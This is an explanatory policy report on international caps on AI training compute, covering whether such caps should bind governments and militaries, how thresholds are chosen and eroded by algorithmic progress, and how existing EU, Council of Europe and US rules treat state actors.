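# Whether limits on AI training compute should bind governments, and whether concentrated AI power enables authoritarian rule

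## What a training-compute cap is and what it would mean to exempt a state

A training-compute cap forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. The idea comes mostly from people who fear that AI will become too capable to control and who want to stop development before then. One of the most detailed versions is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs worldwide until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

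Governments can train models too, or pay others to do it. This raises the questions of whether a cap should apply to governments, including their militaries and intelligence services, and whether putting the strongest AI in a few hands makes authoritarian rule easier to establish or harder to end. The questions are connected because a cap that binds every company but exempts one government would leave that government as the only one with the strongest systems. But enforcing a cap with no exemptions requires somebody with the power to track chips, inspect data centres and restrict research, and people can abuse that power as well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists centralization of power among the risks of regulating AI through computing hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse parts of their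 own draft for authoritarian ends, though they think the present race carries far more of that danger.

In early December 2026, binding international caps on training compute were still only proposals, and recent diplomacy had not come close to adopting one. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The same month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, which is some way short of a ban (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump argued that rules on AI might hold back innovation, and Xi said that people must stay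 in control of it (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two did agree that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, but that agreement does not limit what militaries train (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The AI industry has moved a little toward limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and keep to them until they can better understand and monitor what their systems do. On 2 December, Fauchet (2026) was still calling for a global agreement in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*. In the version of their draft published in July 2026, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) wrote that the political will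 for it did not yet exist.

### Training, chips and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. A computer runs data through the model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

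Both kinds of work need specialised chips. The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). At its rated speed, an H100 performs 989 trillion floating-point operations, or FLOP, a second. Each is an arithmetic operation on numbers stored in floating-point format. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total number of operations used in training to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's operations per second something like the car's speed. A cap limits the total, so a developer with slow chips could still exceed it by running them for long enough.

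For a language model, one line of arithmetic gives a decent estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about 4 more operations.

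DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, makes a convenient example. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them take part in processing any given token, so the smaller number goes into the formula. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

As a rough check, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A single H100 at its rated speed would need about 105 years to do the V3 run. Two thousand could finish in a month or two, even though real clusters run well below their rated speed. Sixteen, the largest group the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would need more than six years at full speed. Because a run this large needs so many chips to finish in a practical time, people who want to limit training also want to know where the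 chips are.

The formula describes the basic case, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. It is less reliable when the developer relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and software rewards the good attempts, because generating the attempts also uses compute. Treaty drafters therefore define their terms broadly. Scher and colleagues define a "training run" to include later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. They also count every low-precision operation in full, so a developer cannot reduce the total by switching to a coarser number format.

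Answering a query with a trained model (inference) takes far less compute than training it, at about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. A thousand-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes roughly 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the training run used as much compute as about 44 billion such answers. A cap on training doesn't limit inference, so a government that already holds a capable model could run it on every chip it owns, for surveillance or anything else, without breaking the rule. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because, they argue, controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

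### Caps and reporting thresholds

The best-known laws on training compute set a reporting threshold rather than a cap. Training above a given number of FLOP stays legal but brings duties such as notifying the government or testing the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, worked this way, and so does the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Pistillo and colleagues defend compute thresholds as a filter for picking out models for closer scrutiny, and they warn against treating the number as an end in itself.

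Under a cap, a training run above the compute limit is illegal no matter how much the developer discloses. Andrea Miotti and a co-author wrote an early example, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and called its main provision a ban. The MIRI draft combines a cap with a stricter version of the reporting threshold. It lets developers train small models freely, requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for medium-sized runs, and bans large runs.

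A government that is exempt from a reporting threshold can secretly train models that its companies could also train but would have to report. If it is exempt from a cap, it can train models with more compute than anyone else is allowed to use.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, since the worry is about what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training. Developers can calculate compute in advance, using the multiplication above, because they choose the model's size and the amount of data. Pistillo and colleagues add that compute tracks performance reasonably well, that regulators can verify it after the run, and that a well-placed threshold leaves out academics and small firms because the most advanced runs cost millions of dollars. Compute is still a proxy for capability, since better algorithms let developers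 reach the same capability with less compute each year, and some narrow models could be dangerous without much compute at all.

The other attraction of capping compute is that chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Thousands of chips in one place draw a lot of power, and a small number of companies dominate the key steps in making them, as Sastry and colleagues point out. A regulator can therefore find a large cluster, and a supplier can refuse to sell. These controls are strong against a company but look weaker against a government that has jurisdiction over the suppliers, can classify its own data centres, or is backing a chip industry at home. Bessent said in November that China was trying to build its own supply of AI chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

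### Four ways a state can escape a cap

In this report, a state exemption is any rule or practice that lets a government train above a cap that binds others. The most straightforward kind is a national-security exclusion, a clause that places military, defence or intelligence activity outside a law's scope, so the government does not need permission for it. The EU's AI Act has such a clause.

With a licence, the cap applies to everyone, but some authority can permit particular actors or activities to exceed it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training beyond a critical threshold, but leaves room for authorised actors to operate clusters above it. How far such a cap binds a government depends on who grants the licences. When a government licenses its own laboratory, the applicant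 and the regulator are the same party, and the licence differs little from excluding the government from the cap. The MIRI draft tries to avoid this by having an international technical body decide on exceptions, for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and by giving the United States and China a veto each. Neither could license itself alone, though the two could presumably still arrange an exception they both wanted.

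A joint project is a single, internationally run AI programme that may train above the cap while every country's own laboratories stay below it. Sastry and colleagues include a joint "megaproject" among the ways governments could steer computing power, and Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions. No single state is formally exempt, but whether one is exempt in practice depends largely on which state hosts the data centre, supplies the staff and controls the finished model.

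A government can also exempt itself in practice by signing a treaty that binds it in full, then training above the cap at a site no inspector can enter. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but they list covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one way their agreement might fail. They also expect that if countries volunteered their chips for monitoring, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. Better wording cannot fix this. It is arguably worse than an open exclusion, because other countries can read an exclusion and refuse to sign, while an obligation that nobody can check favours whichever government is most willing to cheat.

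A country that stays out of the treaty is a separate problem. The cap doesn't bind it, so it needs no exemption, and members can respond with outside pressure, such as export controls and sanctions.

### Which laboratories count as the state

Ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies are clearly state actors. Companies are harder to classify, because private firms train most of the strongest models and governments are among their customers. A workable test is whether the government directs the work. Similarly, the international law of state responsibility treats a private party's conduct as the state's own when that party acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. By this test, a privately owned laboratory is a state actor when it trains a model to a defence ministry's order and specification, but not when it trains one for the public and later sells the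 army access to it.

Many contracts would fall in between. Suppose a firm trains a model at ten times the cap under a military contract, removes the classified material, and sells the rest to ordinary businesses. If the law excludes national security, the firm has an incentive to describe the run as military. The MIRI draft avoids this dispute by having each country promise neither to conduct runs above the cap nor to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. The laboratory's status then doesn't affect whether the run is legal, though it would if a state had an exemption that its contractors could use.

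### Authoritarian rule, concentration of power and lock-in

Writers on AI often don't separate these ideas. Scher and colleagues, for instance, warn of "permanent authoritarian lock-in", which is a claim about both a kind of regime and how long it lasts.

Authoritarian rule is government that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections and that courts, legislatures, the press and opposition parties cannot effectively restrain. Many such governments exist today, and they came to power without advanced AI.

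Concentration of power means that a small group gains control that other people and institutions can no longer check or remove. The group does not have to be a government. Scher and colleagues expect that on the present course a private company would build superintelligence, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, and that between one and ten people would control it. This could happen in a country that still holds elections, at least for a while.

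A political order is locked in when it is so stable that nobody can realistically change it for a very long time. Dictatorships have often failed to achieve this. Portugal's Estado Novo, for example, lasted four decades but fell in 1974, when army officers turned against it. An order that isn't a dictatorship could also be locked in, such as a treaty organisation that no member could amend or leave.

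The distinction affects what a piece of evidence can support. If police with facial-recognition cameras prove better at preventing protests, that is a reason to think AI helps authoritarian governments rule. It is much harder to show that AI would also have kept those Portuguese officers in their barracks.

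## How the compute limit is chosen and why the number is disputed

Existing laws and proposals set limits from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP, a 100,000-fold range. The limits vary partly because people disagree about risk and partly because the limits serve different purposes. A government can set a reporting threshold near the compute used to train the largest current models and adjust it later. A ban has to be set below the compute needed to train the first dangerous model, and nobody knows how much that is.

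The highest number comes from the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. The last column of the table shows how many H100s would reach each total in 30 days at their rated speed. Real clusters would need two or three times as many.

| Rule or proposal | Number | Effect | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents | 3,900 |
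| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer had to report its training and safety tests to the government | 39,000 |
| Aguirre, training | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban | 390,000 |
| Aguirre, running a model | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Ban | about 100,000 at once |
| Scher and colleagues, new models | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 390 |
| Scher and colleagues, further training of existing models | 10²³ FLOP | Ban | 39 |
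| Scher and colleagues, monitoring line | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run in advance | 4 |

The US order also set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Aguirre's limit on operations per second is unusual because it restricts inference as well as training.

### Why MIRI put the ban below existing models

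Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, although by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that, including DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times as much. They argue for starting low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. They expected models below 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with the methods of 2025, and they wanted a buffer in case methods improved.

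Arms control offers some precedent for a limit below the current maximum. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out thousands of warheads each. The comparison is limited, though, because the MIRI draft doesn't make anyone scrap a model. Developers have published the weights (the trained parameters) of many of the models above the limit, and no government could realistically stop people from running them.

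Greatly improving existing models takes a lot of chips, so governments could prevent it, which is why there is a separate 10²³ limit on further training. The monitoring threshold is 10²² because a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident, since sixteen H100s take about a week to reach it, and because models of that size had so far looked harmless. Scher and colleagues call all of these numbers best guesses that need more study.

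### How quickly a fixed limit ages

The steady improvement in training methods is known as algorithmic progress. If it cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a run of *C* FLOP matches a present-day run of

*C* × *r*ᵗ

Scher and colleagues assume that *r* is 3. After five years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run today of 10²⁴ × 3⁵, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. At the same rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Computation also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so the money required falls nearly fourfold each year.

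To keep catching the same capabilities, inspectors would also have to lower the MIRI draft's chip-monitoring threshold from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and monitor even single H100s after three. A gaming PC with a third of an H100's capacity would exceed the threshold in the fourth year, and one with a tenth would exceed it before the end of the fifth. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

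The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who used models from 2012 to 2023. They looked mainly at pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold, but from the falling price of running open models, a slightly different measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, but it cites a 2024 study, so it adds little independent evidence.

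Estimates that use recent models and count post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least compute. The median line shows the required compute falling 16-fold per year, and a weighted average shows it falling 60-fold. The post's final estimate is about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold in its newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an interval from 2 to 50.

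These intervals are wide because developers often don't disclose their training compute, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and a trend line may rest on a handful of models. According to the Epoch AI post, one criticism of Ho's own statistical method, which treats all laboratories as equally efficient, could be "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Other estimates of algorithmic progress are low. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to a better balance between model size and amount of data, and to the replacement of an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's benefit grows with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at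 3 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI calculates that the paper's overall result amounts to about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Present-day run that 10²⁴ FLOP would match after five years | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 |
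| Epoch AI | 10× | 10²⁹ | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 20× | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.5 |

The five-year figures in the bottom two rows shouldn't be taken literally, since nobody has shown that such rates could last that long. The last column is more useful. If drafters plan for threefold progress and get tenfold, their limit will be as outdated after two years as they expected it to be after four.

A cap may also stay effective for longer than past algorithmic progress suggests. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and if some methods help more at larger scales, part of the measured progress came from that growth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without the extra compute. A cap would stop that growth, so later gains could be smaller too. It's hard to know how much weight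 to give this argument, because the experiments behind it used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the result for 10²³ is an extrapolation. Epoch AI also notes that models improved a lot in the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the role of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models with combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models.

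The newest evidence is harder to convert into a rate. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

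This doesn't mean that algorithmic progress became seven times faster, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and separating the two effects requires knowing how much compute went into each model. A pseudonymous forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the curve is weak evidence about whether the threefold figure is right, but it does suggest that a limit can become outdated in jumps.

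Threefold progress a year still looks like a reasonable estimate for pretraining, but it is probably too low once all the ways a developer can now improve a model are counted. Even at threefold, a 10²⁴ run in December 2026 would be as good as a 5 × 10²⁴ run in mid-2025, which is slightly more compute than DeepSeek-R1 used. At tenfold, it would match a mid-2025 run of 3 × 10²⁵. Much of the buffer in the 2025 draft may therefore already be gone.

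The natural response is to lower the limit regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel use a broad set of capability tests and cut the limit when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A lower limit requires monitoring smaller groups of chips, so the cuts can't continue forever.

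### Technical objections to counting training compute

A cap on training compute doesn't limit how long a reasoning model can work on a problem during inference, and these models often do better with more time. Barnett (2026) replies in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous results required a great deal of inference, they might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. This helps if the inspectors also check what the chips are doing. It doesn't help with a model that is dangerous in ordinary use, since a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Aguirre's limit on operations per second addresses heavy inference, but it also misses models that are dangerous in ordinary use.

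Much of the recent improvement in AI came after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little change in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

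The MIRI draft handles this better than a limit on pretraining alone would, because it counts reinforcement learning as training and has the separate 10²³ FLOP limit for older models. But a developer who makes reinforcement learning much more efficient can still improve an old model a lot within that limit, and most estimates of algorithmic progress don't measure post-training well.

Post-training is an even bigger problem for perplexity, the main alternative to counting FLOP. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common measure for safety standards. Limits based on perplexity would go out of date more slowly, because a better pretraining method lowers perplexity whatever the compute. But perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea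 but warns of drawbacks. Lorica reports that Anthropic thinks such a limit would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. FLOP counts mean the same thing at every laboratory, but Mowshowitz adds that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories because they depend on the data and on how a model divides text into tokens.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Every existing model above a cap could serve as a teacher, and under the MIRI draft's definition of a training run, the teacher's own compute doesn't seem to count toward the student's total. The draft partly addresses this by limiting runs above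 10²² FLOP to methods on an approved list. The list covers ways of generating data, so inspectors could refuse to allow distillation in those runs, but not in smaller ones. Because distillation mostly helps a model catch up with its teacher, it threatens a rule meant to keep capabilities scarce more than one meant to stop anybody from building superintelligence.

**Distributed training.** A developer could split a large run among many small sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week at the chips' rated speed. The chips would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford. In practice the run would take longer, because the sites must keep exchanging updates over slow connections. It would still be illegal, but inspectors might not notice it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of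 unmonitored sites, lowering their maximum size, and having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks. Intelligence agencies could also look for such operations.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker also argued that the American and European thresholds had little scientific justification. One example was Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, which did worse on a public leaderboard than the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

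The formula for training compute gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and about 7 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B, so the MIRI limit would have banned Falcon, the weaker model, and allowed Llama 3 8B, the stronger one. Hooker was criticising reporting thresholds, and recommended adjusting them over time and combining compute with other measures of risk. Both are harder to do with a ban, because a developer needs to know before training whether the run is legal.

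Defenders of a cap can reply that it doesn't have to rank models correctly as long as it is low enough that nobody can train a dangerous model beneath it, even if it also bans some harmless ones. This is a fair answer to the Falcon example, but it depends on the cap staying low enough as training methods improve.

### Why defenders of a cap also want to restrict research

Scher and colleagues recommend restricting research, though they call doing so "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that capabilities come from both compute and methods, so if governments limit only compute, better methods will keep raising capabilities. They worry more about sudden jumps than about steady progress, which would give some warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A different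 approach to AI might need so little compute that a cap would hardly matter. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Under the MIRI draft, governments would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, but allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Officials would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check the code of medium-sized training runs for methods that aren't on the approved list. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research.

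If Patel and Han are right about where efficiency gains come from, restrictions that covered model architectures but not data would miss most of the gains, at least for small models. The MIRI draft does cover the selection and generation of data. But cleaning up a dataset is ordinary work in statistics, medicine and commercial software, so a rule limiting how well developers may do it for general-purpose models would be hard to write and even harder to enforce.

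Under the rules, researchers would lose the freedom to pursue and publish certain ideas, and the public would lose any benefits those ideas might have brought. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the damage to other fields negligible, but accept that the rules may have to cover AI research fairly broadly. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments unwilling to open military data centres to inspectors may be just as unwilling to open classified research programmes.

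AI itself may be the biggest problem for this part of the plan, because interviews only work on people. Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. That may be soon, since Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

### The objection from fairness

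A cap that applied equally to every country would still favor those that had already trained larger models. Suppose one country has a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train when a cap of 10²⁴ comes into force. It keeps that model, but a country without one can't legally train its equal until methods have improved a hundredfold, which would take a little over four years at a threefold improvement a year. The research restrictions are meant to prevent that improvement, so the better they work, the longer the first country keeps its lead.

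Open models lessen this, because anyone can download and run them. The United States would also lose its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan. Countries that join would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stay out would face controls on their access to chips. But the United States and China would each hold a veto over changes to the compute limit, and other countries could at first join discussions only by invitation.

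There was a similar argument over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues model parts of their MIRI draft on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and bars every other member from having the weapons. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, attacked that division in an essay titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. India never joined the treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons that May. The MIRI draft is formally less unequal because it also forbids the United States and China from doing new training above the limit, but both would keep the models they had already trained.

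In July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China, called for AI governance that protects every country's right to benefit from the technology and develop its own capabilities. They weren't responding to a proposed compute cap, so their statement is only indirect evidence of how they would receive one. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins at the University of Oxford, found that the cloud data centres best suited to training AI are concentrated in a small number of countries, which leaves most governments with little ability to regulate AI through hardware on their own territory.

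A higher limit would be fairer to latecomers. Under Aguirre's 10²⁷ limit, a latecomer with enough money and chips could legally match any training run publicly known when the proposal came out in early 2025. But that limit is a thousand times higher than the MIRI draft's, so it would remove the safety margin that Scher and colleagues chose their limit to protect.

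## How existing laws and official commitments treat governments

Existing laws set reporting thresholds, not caps, so lawmakers have not yet had to decide whether a ban on large training runs should bind their own armed forces. European negotiators expressly excluded defence from their rules. American lawmakers mostly wrote rules for companies and didn't mention the military, which has nearly the same effect.

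### The EU AI Act

Under Article 2(3), the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exemption depends only on purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The article also excludes areas outside EU law and protects member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of organisation a state entrusts with the work. Systems that stay outside the EU are also exempt if their output is used inside it exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

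The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. According to Recital 24, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the act, the act still covers a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system when somebody uses it for ordinary policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily.

It is less clear whether Article 2(3) covers the models subject to the compute threshold, because it excludes only military "systems". The act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, the trained network, from an AI system, a product such as a chatbot built around it. The wording seems deliberate, since two later paragraphs of the same article, on scientific research and on testing before release, exclude "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, a company that sells a general-purpose model only to a defence ministry must still notify the European Commission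 and test the model.

A member state might successfully dispute that reading. Article 2(3) opens by protecting national-security powers in general, without distinguishing between systems and models. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The Commission could insist that the supplier had to notify it and still have trouble learning anything about the model.

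A ministry that trains its own model has a stronger case for falling outside the act. The act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, but most of a provider's duties depend on placing the model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A model that never leaves a defence laboratory isn't on the market. Recital 97 broadens this slightly by treating a model as marketed once its developer puts a system containing it into service, unless the use is purely internal and doesn't affect people's rights. Without Article 2(3), an intelligence agency that used its own model to watch the public might therefore come under the act, while a military laboratory that only trained and studied one probably would not.

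A compute cap couldn't work this way. It has to apply when training starts, whether or not anybody ever sells the result.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty has no compute threshold, but it was written with governments in mind from the start. Article 3(1) obliges each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Parties have more freedom in how they deal with other private actors.

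The convention's security exceptions differ in strength. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human-rights law, and democratic institutions. A country could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention altogether, so countries have no such choice there.

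Article 3(3) also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A health ministry's training run would therefore mostly fall outside the convention, even if it had nothing to do with national security.

Governments have made some promises that apply specifically to armed forces. More than 50 countries have endorsed the US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which isn't legally binding. The declaration covers areas such as testing, senior oversight and the ability to switch a system off, but it doesn't limit how large a model a military may train.

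### Legal reasons for leaving defence out

The European exclusions follow partly from limits on the powers of the EU and the Council of Europe. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its remit. Recital 24 of the AI Act adds that international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. These limits would not stop the same countries from accepting a compute cap in a separate treaty. They have already accepted similar constraints in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds their armed forces and provides for international inspections of military sites.

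Secrecy is a weaker reason for a complete exclusion. A rival that saw notice of a very large training run would learn roughly how many chips a military has and when to expect a new model. But a legislature can keep the duty to report while requiring that reports go to officials with security clearances and not to the public.

Governments also want to keep command of their own forces. A duty to notify would limit that command only slightly, but a power to block models would limit it much more because a civilian regulator or a court could stop a defence programme. In the United States, the regulator would usually belong to the executive branch, so if the Commerce Department tried to halt a Pentagon model, the president would probably settle the dispute.

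### Objections during the European negotiations

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Member governments added an exclusion for national security in their December 2022 negotiating position, and it stayed in the final law. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, European Digital Rights and other groups objected that "national security" can be defined broadly and that the government invoking it would also decide what it means. They feared that agencies could use the exclusion for surveillance that the rest of the act restricts.

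Critics also had a legal argument against the claim that the EU treaties required such a broad exclusion. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and others had challenged national laws that made telecommunications companies keep data about their customers. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held in that case that a government does not escape EU law merely because it acts to protect national security.

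This is a good argument, but the court was dealing with duties that governments had imposed on private companies. It treated measures that a state carries out itself, without imposing such duties on companies, as mainly a matter for national law. The ruling therefore gives the EU a better claim to regulate a company that trains a model for an army than to regulate an army that trains its own.

The Council of Europe negotiations produced a similar dispute. In early 2023, governments moved the drafting into closed sessions, which excluded civil-society observers. A year later, a large group of organisations and academics published an open letter urging negotiators to cover companies as fully as public bodies and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The final convention includes exemptions for both national security and defence.

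Nearly all of these objections were about how police and intelligence agencies would use AI on people, so they only indirectly support limiting what a military may train. But the objection that governments would judge their own national security claims applies equally to a cap on training compute.

### American and Chinese rules written for companies

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to collect information about large training runs. "Companies" developing or intending to develop models above the order's compute threshold had to report. This included firms working for the Pentagon, since the reporting clause made no exception for military work, but not defence laboratories, which were not companies.

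The order called for a separate national-security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, which Biden issued in October 2024. The memorandum and its companion framework mostly regulated what agencies did with AI. For example, agencies could not use it to remove human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, or to suppress free speech unlawfully. Neither document capped training compute. The split between civilian and military rules has outlasted the order. The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, includes provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

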